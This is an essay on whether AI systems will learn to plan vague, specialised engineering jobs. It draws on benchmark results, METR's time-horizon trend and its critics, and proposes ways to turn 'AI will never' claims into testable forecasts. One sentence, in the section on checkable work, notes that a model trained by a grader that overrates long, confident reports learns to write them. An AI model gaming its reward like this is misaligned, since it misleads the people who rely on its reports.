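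Much engineering software is graphical, which has been a handicap for AI agents. About a third of the public tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* call mainly for graphical software, but the agents used it much less than that. Models have since become better at operating such software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the new model a score of 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement removes one reason for agents to avoid the proper tool, though they still need to know which analysis to run.

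The hardest recent test that includes engineering is GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 1 November 2026. Its 206 tasks come from 14 specialised suppliers and cover eleven fields, including chip design, hardware design and materials science. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12 per cent. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than four weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4 per cent.

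These totals are at best a rough guide to performance in engineering, because they combine chip and hardware design with law, finance and biology, and a model good at one may be poor at another. The legal and finance tasks normally give no partial credit. In biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment, safety filters sometimes stop a model from attempting the task, which lowers the scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra for reasons unrelated to their ability.

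These tests leave out large parts of engineering. Sun and colleagues excluded industries whose core work isn't digital, and the Remote Labor Index covers only work that people can do remotely. Neither would include a job in which the engineer has to check in person how the plates are stacked. Even for digital work, the 152 public tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* average fewer than three per subfield, which is too few to show whether an agent is good at tooling design, for example.

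Commercial incentives may keep small trades out of such tests. Kan and colleagues chose the fields where they expect the most advanced models to have the greatest impact. That makes sense for tracking the leading models, but a trade with a few hundred practitioners would be among the last to be tested.

### How vague were the requests?

Epoch AI noted that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from a wide range of American jobs. Yet the effect on the economy was still muted, and Ho couldn't get AI to publish a newsletter. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the benchmarks GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expected AI systems that improved on all three to become more useful in practice. But they found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores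 wouldn't mean AI could do all the work of a profession.

Epoch's own tasks come closer to testing the disputed ability, because the models had to gather some of the context themselves. But somebody at Epoch had already identified the tasks as worth doing.

Some of the best evidence on very short, open requests comes from a user instead of a benchmark. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, describes several such requests in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). In one, he told it to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which water and park projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties, produced sample issues and a marketing plan, and asked before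 sending any requests for public records.

Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed in this business plan at the end of a semester. But he stopped before testing whether Fable could run the business, and some of the infrastructure the plan relied on didn't exist yet. Fable's own estimate of the chance of success was 20 to 40 per cent.

Mollick also asked Fable for an engaging version of a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version, a website for a fifteen-week course with tests, was accurate but dull. When he complained, Fable made a childish game about ringing bells. It interpreted the poems confidently but without using what Auden had written about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but didn't find any of them itself. Mollick isn't sure how much to blame the AI,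 since he may not have said clearly enough what he wanted, though a good teacher would probably have asked him who the course was for.

These are one person's impressions of jobs he picked himself, with no scoring and no human competitor. One is still hard to dismiss, because anyone can see whether the result works. Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a game console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colour of each key and read the knob and joystick, and wrote six games suited to the hardware, including one about cracking a safe. It succeeded on the first attempt, with no help beyond the original request.

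## Does steady progress mean the remaining gaps will close?

Optimists can accept that AI systems fail most of these jobs today and still expect them to succeed, because their argument rests on how fast the systems are improving. The argument has three premises:

1. AI's capability has risen steadily for years.
2. It will keep rising at something like the same rate.
3. What is rising includes the ability to take a vague request, decide which details matter and plan the work.

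For specialised work, the argument that steady progress will close the remaining gaps assumes that this progress includes the ability to design workflows. That is its weakest assumption, because the best-known measurements come from tasks with complete instructions and automatic scoring. Most of the public debate is about a different assumption, that progress will continue.

### Measuring AI in human hours

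The main evidence for steady progress is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

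METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time, the curve is

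ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₁₀(H / t)

Here b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50 per cent horizon, the value of t at which p is one half.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeds at 50 per cent of tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80 per cent of tasks of 25 minutes. The curve through those two points has a b of about 1.9 and predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at 66 per cent of one-hour tasks and 26 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

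The 80 per cent horizon is so much shorter than the 50 per cent horizon because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5's success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent only when tasks are less than a fifth as long. By the same curve, it would reach 99 per cent on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. For a client who can't easily check the work, the 80 per cent figure matters more than the 50 per cent one.

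A model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would help only with the mixed group.

### From fifty minutes to a working week

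In March 2025, METR put the horizon of the leading models at about 50 minutes and estimated that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, cites 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra's is about a working week.

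| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| o3 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

METR changed its tasks along the way, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

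2^(12/d)

A doubling every seven months multiplies the length by 3.3 in a year, and a doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 10. Starting from 50 minutes, 18 months of growth leads to about 5 hours at the slower rate and about 27 hours at the faster one, compared with 40 hours in a working week. Progress since March 2025 has been much closer to the faster rate.

The time horizons of individual models are very uncertain. Cotra reported a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which was this wide because few of the tasks were hard enough to test the model. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the task set it was then using. As of its January update, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the November set are also estimates.

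The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning a 40-hour horizon into 17 hours or 92. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR's stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and bias the trend.

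Even with these reservations, the evidence for steady progress on well-specified software work is strong.

### Will the trend last?

METR fits an exponential trend because it matches the data far better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because it sees no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and METR acknowledges that small differences in the data would imply very different ceilings. The fit therefore can't show where the growth will end.

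Any forecast has to consider what causes the growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is scored on them. Companies could scale this up quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, they can expand it only as fast as they buy chips, and after 2030 further growth at that rate would cost trillions of dollars. The post's best guess was that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure suggests that the slowdown had not begun by late 2026, but it could still begin by the end of 2027.

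Growth could also speed up if AI helps build better AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

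So it is reasonable to expect at least some further growth, but not to assume that the doubling every 3.6 months will continue. For the workshop, slower growth would mainly delay the outcome, unless growth stopped altogether.

### No scale with equal steps

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) objects to the idea of a growth rate for AI capability, because talk of exponential progress or of "hitting the wall" needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. The step from 20 °C to 30 °C is the same size as the step from 30 °C to 40 °C, but neither AI capability nor human ability has a scale like this. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50 per cent better.

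Lewis gives an example from METR's data. If an extra hour of time horizon always meant the same gain in capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (about seven hours) would be a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5 (about five), which hardly anyone believes. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same history looks more like a straight line. Lewis thinks the two graphs are essentially the same picture with the vertical axis stretched differently, and that neither stretch is the right one.

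Two measures of progress that accelerate together don't necessarily confirm each other. People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in how they design them could make both measures appear to accelerate.

METR's own tasks provide statistical evidence for part of this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly each time tasks get ten times longer. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra length hardly made tasks harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly evenly. The easy stretch may have made earlier models look better than they were, but it can't explain the recent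 doublings, which all happened well above 30 minutes.

Lewis's objection weakens predictions of when AI will plan specialised work more than predictions that it will. He accepts that a higher score usually indicates a better model, and the prediction that AI will eventually do this work only requires models to keep improving until they are good enough. But nobody knows where "good enough" lies on the time-horizon scale, so we can't tell by extending the line to 2028 whether models will have reached it by then. Counting finished jobs avoids some of the problem. When the number of freelance projects that agents completed acceptably rose from 6 to 38 out of 240, clients could see what had changed without any theory of capability.

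### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR acknowledges that its tasks, unlike ordinary work, are self-contained and well specified, and can be scored by a program. In its first paper, METR found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks. It later found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

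METR specifies its tasks fully, so it has already done what the engineer does when she asks whether the plates hang or lie in a stack. A long horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent can plan and carry out work towards a stated goal, but almost no evidence that it would notice a goal left unstated.

Optimists reply that AI may still improve as quickly at messy work even if it is worse at it. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, accuses sceptics of confusing being worse at something with improving slowly. METR's work in other fields gives this some support, because it found similar exponential trends with different absolute horizons. If an agent's horizon on messy work were a tenth of its horizon on clean work and both doubled every 3.6 months, messy work would be only about a year behind. If the horizon on messy work doubled more slowly, the gap would keep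 growing, which would be a much bigger problem for the optimists' argument.

### What happens inside OpenAI

*Research acceleration*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI, the company behind GPT-6 Astra, covers how much its researchers use agents, what they use them for and what results they get. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Both kinds of work are technical and digital, yet the results differ widely, so one figure may not describe a whole field.

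If success falls with task length in the usual way, a 46 per cent success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50 per cent time horizon of roughly two or three hours. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam finds a starker contrast at 80 per cent success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also compares OpenAI's unadjusted figure, about 12 minutes, with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September, a ratio of 133.

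Naam took the longer horizons in these ratios from extrapolations that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR horizon, not from METR's own measurements. METR's first paper allows a rough check, because it put 80 per cent horizons at about a fifth of the 50 per cent ones. That would give GPT-6 Astra an 80 per cent horizon of about 8 hours, which is 30 times OpenAI's adjusted figure and 40 times the unadjusted one. The ratio of 33 therefore looks about right, and the ratio of 133 looks too high.

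Even the ratio of 33 compares times for people with different knowledge of the project. METR times people who are new to it, such as a freelancer on their first day, whereas a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code and its history. A job that takes the researcher 16 minutes might take a newcomer two hours, which would reduce the ratio from 33 to about 4. Staff also choose which tasks to give to agents, and may hand over harder ones as the agents improve.

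Some real tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. Suppose a tenth of requests are impossible, perhaps because the data no longer exist. An agent then has to succeed at 89 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that more than halves the measured horizon. If a fifth of requests are impossible, only an agent that succeeds at all the rest could reach 80 per cent, however short the tasks. Few of METR's tasks are impossible, since people have completed most of them.

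These differences could explain much of the gap, but probably not Naam's other finding. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Newcomers' lack of context can make METR's horizons longer, but it doesn't obviously make them grow faster. If real research keeps lagging like this, the optimists will be wrong that messy work is just a few doublings behind. But four months at one company is a short record, and a change in what staff asked agents to do could have produced the same result.

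### Surges or a rising tide

Researchers at MIT tested how AI progresses across ordinary office work. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasts two patterns of progress. In "crashing waves", AI goes from almost never succeeding at a group of tasks to almost always succeeding within a few years. In a "rising tide", performance improves gradually on many tasks. METR's steep curves suggest waves, because tasks of a given length go quickly from out of reach to routine as the time horizon lengthens.

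*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on about 12,000 examples of more than 6,000 tasks, based on the US government's descriptions of what people do at work. People with experience of the job rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept it without edits. Overall, 60 per cent of answers met that standard, and 27 per cent were better than an average worker's.

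Task length had surprisingly little effect on success. Making a task ten times longer reduced the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would lower a 60 per cent success rate to about 53 per cent. When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's original data in the same way, the reduction was 1.08, which would lower 60 per cent to about 34 per cent. They tested several explanations, including the very short tasks in METR's data and errors in the reported durations, and concluded that the different kinds of task probably explain the gap. METR's tasks are mostly technical problems with definite answers, whereas those used by Mertens and colleagues are open-ended and draw on a wider mix of knowledge.

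Progress was also gradual. Success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks.

These results show that a doubling time can be misleading. On a measure like METR's, the horizon in the MIT data doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's own figure. But the curve is so flat that a small rise in success lengthens the horizon greatly. The gain from 60 to 70 per cent adds 0.44 to the log-odds. Divided by the slope of 0.27, that makes the horizon about 40 times as long, or more than five doublings in 15 months. With a slope of 1.08, the same gain would be 1.4 doublings, about one every 11 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates for this reason. If the trend continues, they expect 88 to 97 per cent of answers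 to be at least minimally acceptable by 2030, which they call an upper bound because growth in computing may slow.

The study covers far more occupations than METR's. Architecture and engineering did a little worse than average, with 55 per cent of answers acceptable, and had one of the steepest declines in success as tasks got longer. Legal work had the lowest success rate (50 per cent), and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest (69 per cent). These figures cover only tasks that a model could plausibly help with through text. Mertens and colleagues first used GPT-4 to estimate how much time a model would save on each task, and removed tasks where the estimate was below 10 per cent.

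Like METR's, the study is limited as evidence in the dispute over vague requests, because every prompt contained all the information the model needed. Answers were also limited to 700 words. The engineering tasks would take a person 21 hours on average, but a good 700-word answer doesn't show that a model could handle the files, colleagues and corrections that take up those hours.

An agent's success rate on whole jobs could still rise sharply even if each ability behind it improves gradually. Suppose a job requires the agent to notice the gaps, choose what to ignore, order and check the steps, and carry them out, and that success at each of the four is independent. An agent that succeeds at each 60 per cent of the time completes 13 per cent of jobs, and raising that rate to 90 per cent brings the total to 66 per cent. A client who gave up on the agent at the lower level might be surprised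 by how useful it was a few years later.

### Why checkable work improves faster

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. For a programming task, the score can come from tests that run in seconds. Newsroom America notes that this method has driven gains in coding and maths but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. When Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress, the three measures that showed one were concentrated in programming and maths. Epoch cautioned that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

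Slow feedback is one obstacle to closing the remaining gaps. Developers can train a model on cooling calculations by running a simulation thousands of times in an afternoon, but a coating meant to prevent rust for 15 years takes 15 years to test fully.

Unreliable scoring is another. Suppose that a grader is right with probability q and makes its mistakes at random. The number of verdicts needed to tell an approach that works from one that doesn't grows roughly in proportion to

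q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

With enough money, a developer can average out a grader's random mistakes by collecting more verdicts. A grader that is right 60 per cent of the time needs about 100 times as many as one that is right 95 per cent of the time. Extra verdicts don't correct consistent mistakes. If a grader tends to overrate long, confident reports, the model learns to write them.

Todd replies that verifiability is a matter of degree. He says the standard methods still work on less checkable tasks but take longer, and some of what a model learns on checkable tasks carries over to others. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, though he allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. METR's reviewers also saw models get better at designing evaluations within a year. In the TasteVal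 study of research planning, however, the models' efficiency was improving much faster than the quality of their final results.

Some parts of designing a specialised workflow are easier to train with automatic rewards than others. A developer can delete details from complete requests and reward a model for asking about them, as the training of the small model CLARITI showed. Developers can also use rewards to train a model to order and check steps whenever the final result can be scored reliably. It is much harder to build an automatic reward for asking about something the client never thought of, or for deciding that the client has asked for the wrong thing. Progress on checkable tasks should therefore close some gaps in specialised planning well before others.

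### Evidence that judgement is catching up

The most direct test would compare a model before and after a period of training on only checkable tasks. Experts who didn't know which version was which would grade both on vague requests from unrelated trades. The gains would have carried over if the later version's questions and choice of methods had improved, not just the accuracy of its calculations.

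Only developers can run that experiment, but outsiders could follow the trend. They would need to give each new generation of models the same private set of real requests, without adding the details that clients left out. Human specialists would have to grade the results, since the automated judge for the freelance projects scored GPT-5.5 far too high. OpenAI's internal data could also show the trend if the company kept the mix of tasks constant and continued to publish the results.

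If Todd's estimate of a couple of years' delay is right, expert grades on such a set should rise markedly by about the end of 2028. If horizons on software tasks kept doubling while those grades stayed flat through several generations of models, that would be good evidence that the progress METR measures doesn't extend to this kind of judgement.

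## How can a claim that AI will never do something be tested?

To test the claim that AI will never plan specialised work, somebody has to turn it into a forecast with a date. Even if expert grades on vague requests stay flat until the end of 2028, a later model could prove the claim wrong.

### "Never" and "eventually"

A claim that AI will never do something has the same logical form as a law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of science, restates the conservation of energy as "There is no perpetual motion machine". One working machine would refute this, but no number of failed machines could prove it. Physicists believe it because it belongs to a theory that has passed many other tests, but such a claim about AI has to rely much more on past failures.

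A claim that AI will never do something can be settled only by AI doing it, which proves the claim false. Until then, AI might still do it later. A list of settled claims of this kind will therefore contain only false ones, even if most such claims are true.

The claim that AI will "eventually" do something has the opposite defect. It resembles "unicorns exist", an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Nobody can definitively show that unicorns don't exist, because there is always somewhere else to look. Similarly, an optimist can answer every failure with "not yet", so a list of settled claims of this kind would contain only successes.

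A claim that AI will do something, or that it never will, becomes testable once people agree on a date, a task and a standard. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is which. Under the rules in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. If no computer has passed by the end of 2029, Kapor wins the bet, but a computer could still pass later.

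Even the date needs careful wording. In the Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the deadline was originally "by 2025", which could mean the start or the end of the year. The title later changed to "by the end of 2025".

### Fifty real jobs

A forecast about workflows might read: "By 31 December 2030, an AI system will plan 50 real jobs in niche engineering fields, and specialists will accept its plans about as often as they accept plans by other specialists." The test could go as follows:

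1. Collect five recent jobs from each of ten fields, such as industrial drying or gear cutting. Keep each client's one-paragraph brief exactly as the client wrote it.
2. Give every brief to an AI system and to a human specialist in the field. Both may question the client in writing, and the client doesn't know which of them is asking.
3. Set a cost limit, such as the specialist's usual fee for a plan.
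4. Accept one plan from each, with the steps, their order, the checks and the assumptions.
5. Put all 100 plans into the same format, so that the style doesn't reveal the author.
6. Ask other specialists in the field whether they would use each plan.

Real briefs contain the gaps that clients leave, and a client who knows the job can answer a good question that the brief doesn't hint at, such as whether the steel plates are stacked.

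The graders won't always agree. Two graders who each accept 70 per cent of plans would agree on 58 per cent of them by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), so 80 per cent agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Three graders per plan and a majority vote would make the verdicts more reliable.

The graders could also agree with one another while measuring the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) recommends checking scores against an outside criterion. The organisers could have workshops carry out a sample of the accepted plans to see whether they work. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adds that tests of similar abilities should give similar results, and that tests of different abilities should be distinguishable. If the grades correlated more closely with a system's writing skill than with its results on other vague requests, the graders would probably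 be rewarding good prose.

### What fifty jobs can't show

Suppose the graders accept 30 of the 50 AI plans and 35 of the 50 human plans. The gap is 10 percentage points, and half the width of its 95 per cent interval is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.19

or 19 points. The specialists could really be 29 points better than the AI system, or 9 points worse, so the test can't separate them.

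Comparing the two plans job by job can reduce the margin of error, because some jobs are hard for everyone. Suppose the graders accept both plans for 28 jobs, only the AI plan for 2, only the human plan for 7 and neither for 13. The totals are still 30 and 35, but the margin of error shrinks to about 11 points, which is just too wide to rule out a tie. Without this pairing, the organisers would need about 350 jobs to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points.

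Benchmark designers often skip this kind of calculation. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found that statistical testing was rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the review's figure as 16 per cent.

"About as often" therefore needs an exact rule. The rule shouldn't pass the AI system whenever the difference isn't statistically significant, because a smaller test would then be easier to pass. Requiring the AI system to get at least as many acceptances as the specialists is too strict. If both were equally good, with 70 per cent of their plans acceptable in the long run, the AI system would fail about 46 per cent of the time by chance.

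A more lenient rule would let the AI system pass if it finished up to five plans behind. An equally good system would then pass nearly nine times in ten, but one that was 20 points worse would pass about one time in six. A result of 30 against 35 would fail the strict rule and pass the lenient one, so both sides need to choose the rule before they see any plans.

### Putting a probability on "never"

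Someone who doubts that AI will pass by 2030 can also say how strongly. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a way to score such statements, originally for weather forecasts. In its usual modern form, the Brier score for a single yes-or-no forecast is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Brier added up the scores for both outcomes, "rain" and "no rain", so his own scale runs from 0 to 2.)

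| Stated chance that AI passes | Score if it passes | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The forecaster who said 1 per cent scores 0.04 better if the AI system fails and 0.34 worse if it passes. She would need nine correct forecasts to make up for one such error, so 1 per cent is the better forecast only if such events happen less than about 10.5 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to an optimist who says 99 per cent.

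Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, she should expect a score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. Brier warned that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, "is fooling nobody but himself". Someone who literally means "never" has to put down zero, and gets the worst possible score if the event happens.

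A single result is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster, since events with a 20 per cent chance happen one time in five. The 50-job test is expensive but gives each forecaster only one score. A fair comparison would need many questions about different dates and kinds of work.

### What people argue about afterwards

A $100 bet about AI-generated pictures ran into several of the usual disputes. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that in June 2022 he bet a commenter called Vitor that AI would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly by June 2025. They agreed on five prompts, such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and named a judge. The model would draw ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would win if three of the prompts each produced at least one picture that was right in every detail.

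Three months later, Alexander counted three successes and declared victory. Professional graders counted only one, partly because they judged a basketball to be more orange than red. Alexander agreed to wait, and in June 2025 the judge decided that he had won, after OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five prompts right. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) showed a community forecast of 90 per cent that a model would satisfy the professional graders in 2023. None did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.81.

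**One demonstration or reliable performance.** Vitor soon regretted letting the model use its best picture out of ten, as he explained in a comment on a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus. If each picture has a one in ten chance of being correct, the model has a 65 per cent chance of at least one correct picture per prompt and a 77 per cent chance of winning the bet. With only one picture per prompt, its chance of winning would be under 1 per cent. GPT-4o's pictures were all first attempts, so its success didn't depend on having ten tries. The organisers of the 50-job test should fix the number of attempts and limit the number of AI systems, because the more systems are tested, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck.

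**Help from tools or people.** In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by then. It must do three of them "with little or no human involvement", so the judges have to decide how much help counts as "little". Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 specified a generic harness for a task that involved learning a complex card game. A later project had agents play the game, but in a harness that seemed highly optimised for it. In the 50-job test, the AI system should use the same harness in all ten fields, with an agreed list of tools. Nobody except the client should help it once the brief arrives.

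Marcus and Brundage suggest limiting each task to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, whereas Cotra had in mind roughly what a person would charge. At the $1 million limit, the computing for 50 plans could cost $50 million. Plans that expensive could refute a claim that AI will never do something, but no workshop would buy them. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra could not decide whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, partly because it might take more set-up and money than anybody would want to spend on one. A cost limit should therefore cover set-up as well as computing.

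**Leaked tests.** In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won but points out that any prompt that circulates in public can end up in a model's training data. In his own tests, GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, but it failed four times in a row to draw five characters, including a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. For the 50-job test, the organisers should use jobs that are newer than the model's training data, keep them secret and never reuse them. They can publish a cryptographic hash of the file in advance, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a job later.

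A question may be impossible to settle if the answer depends on particular people. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on a decision by the competition's organisers and closed as "ambiguous" in 2025. Kurzweil and Kapor planned for this sort of problem. If either man is unavailable, a foundation appoints someone to represent his views on the committee that runs the test.

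### When the standard changes

Someone who loses a bet can always say that the test was bad. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck's complaint that whenever a computer learned to do something, such as play good checkers, critics said "that's not thinking". In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues similarly dismiss hypotheses that "retreat before each new success".

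Optimists can change the standard too, by lowering it. According to *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), early researchers judged machine translation by how far it fell short of 100 per cent accuracy, but people later welcomed much less accurate systems because they were useful. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus accuses Chen and colleagues of redefining artificial general intelligence so that current AI qualifies.

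Some changes to a test are justified. *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that intelligence is the process of acquiring new skills, so skill at one ordinary task, such as checkers, never demonstrated it. A test can also measure something real that is only loosely related to what people care about. In Lewis's football example, running speed helps but is a poor measure of how good a player is, so a scout has good reason to stop relying on sprint times.

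Popper's work suggests judging a response to a failed prediction by whether it produces a new prediction that could also fail. When astronomers found that Uranus was off the course that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet had to be and found Neptune there in 1846. Popper contrasted this with Marxists, who he thought had explained away failed predictions without making any new ones that could be tested.

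Suppose an AI system passes the 50-job test and a critic objects that specialists accept plans that don't work. She can test this by having workshops carry out the accepted plans. If the AI plans fail much more often than the human ones, the test was a poor measure, and she can predict that AI will fail a new test that judges plans by their results. If both kinds fail equally often, her objection is no reason to treat the AI system differently. A critic who says only that the ten fields weren't niche enough, and won't name ten that would be, is protecting the claim from being tested.

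It also matters when the critic first raised the objection. Marcus said in June 2022, three years before GPT-4o's success, that the real question was general ability, not particular prompts. In 2025 he predicted that similar failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This change of test is legitimate, though "easy to find" needs a definition. It would not be legitimate if he had treated failures on those five prompts as proof of a limit and then dismissed the successes, because he would have been counting the test only when AI failed it.

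People can improve a test fairly if they do it openly and before they know the result. After a mathematician raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage softened their task about mathematical proofs and published the change. Kurzweil and Kapor allowed changes to their rules only if the rules turned out to be inconsistent, unfair, impractical or contrary to Turing's intent.

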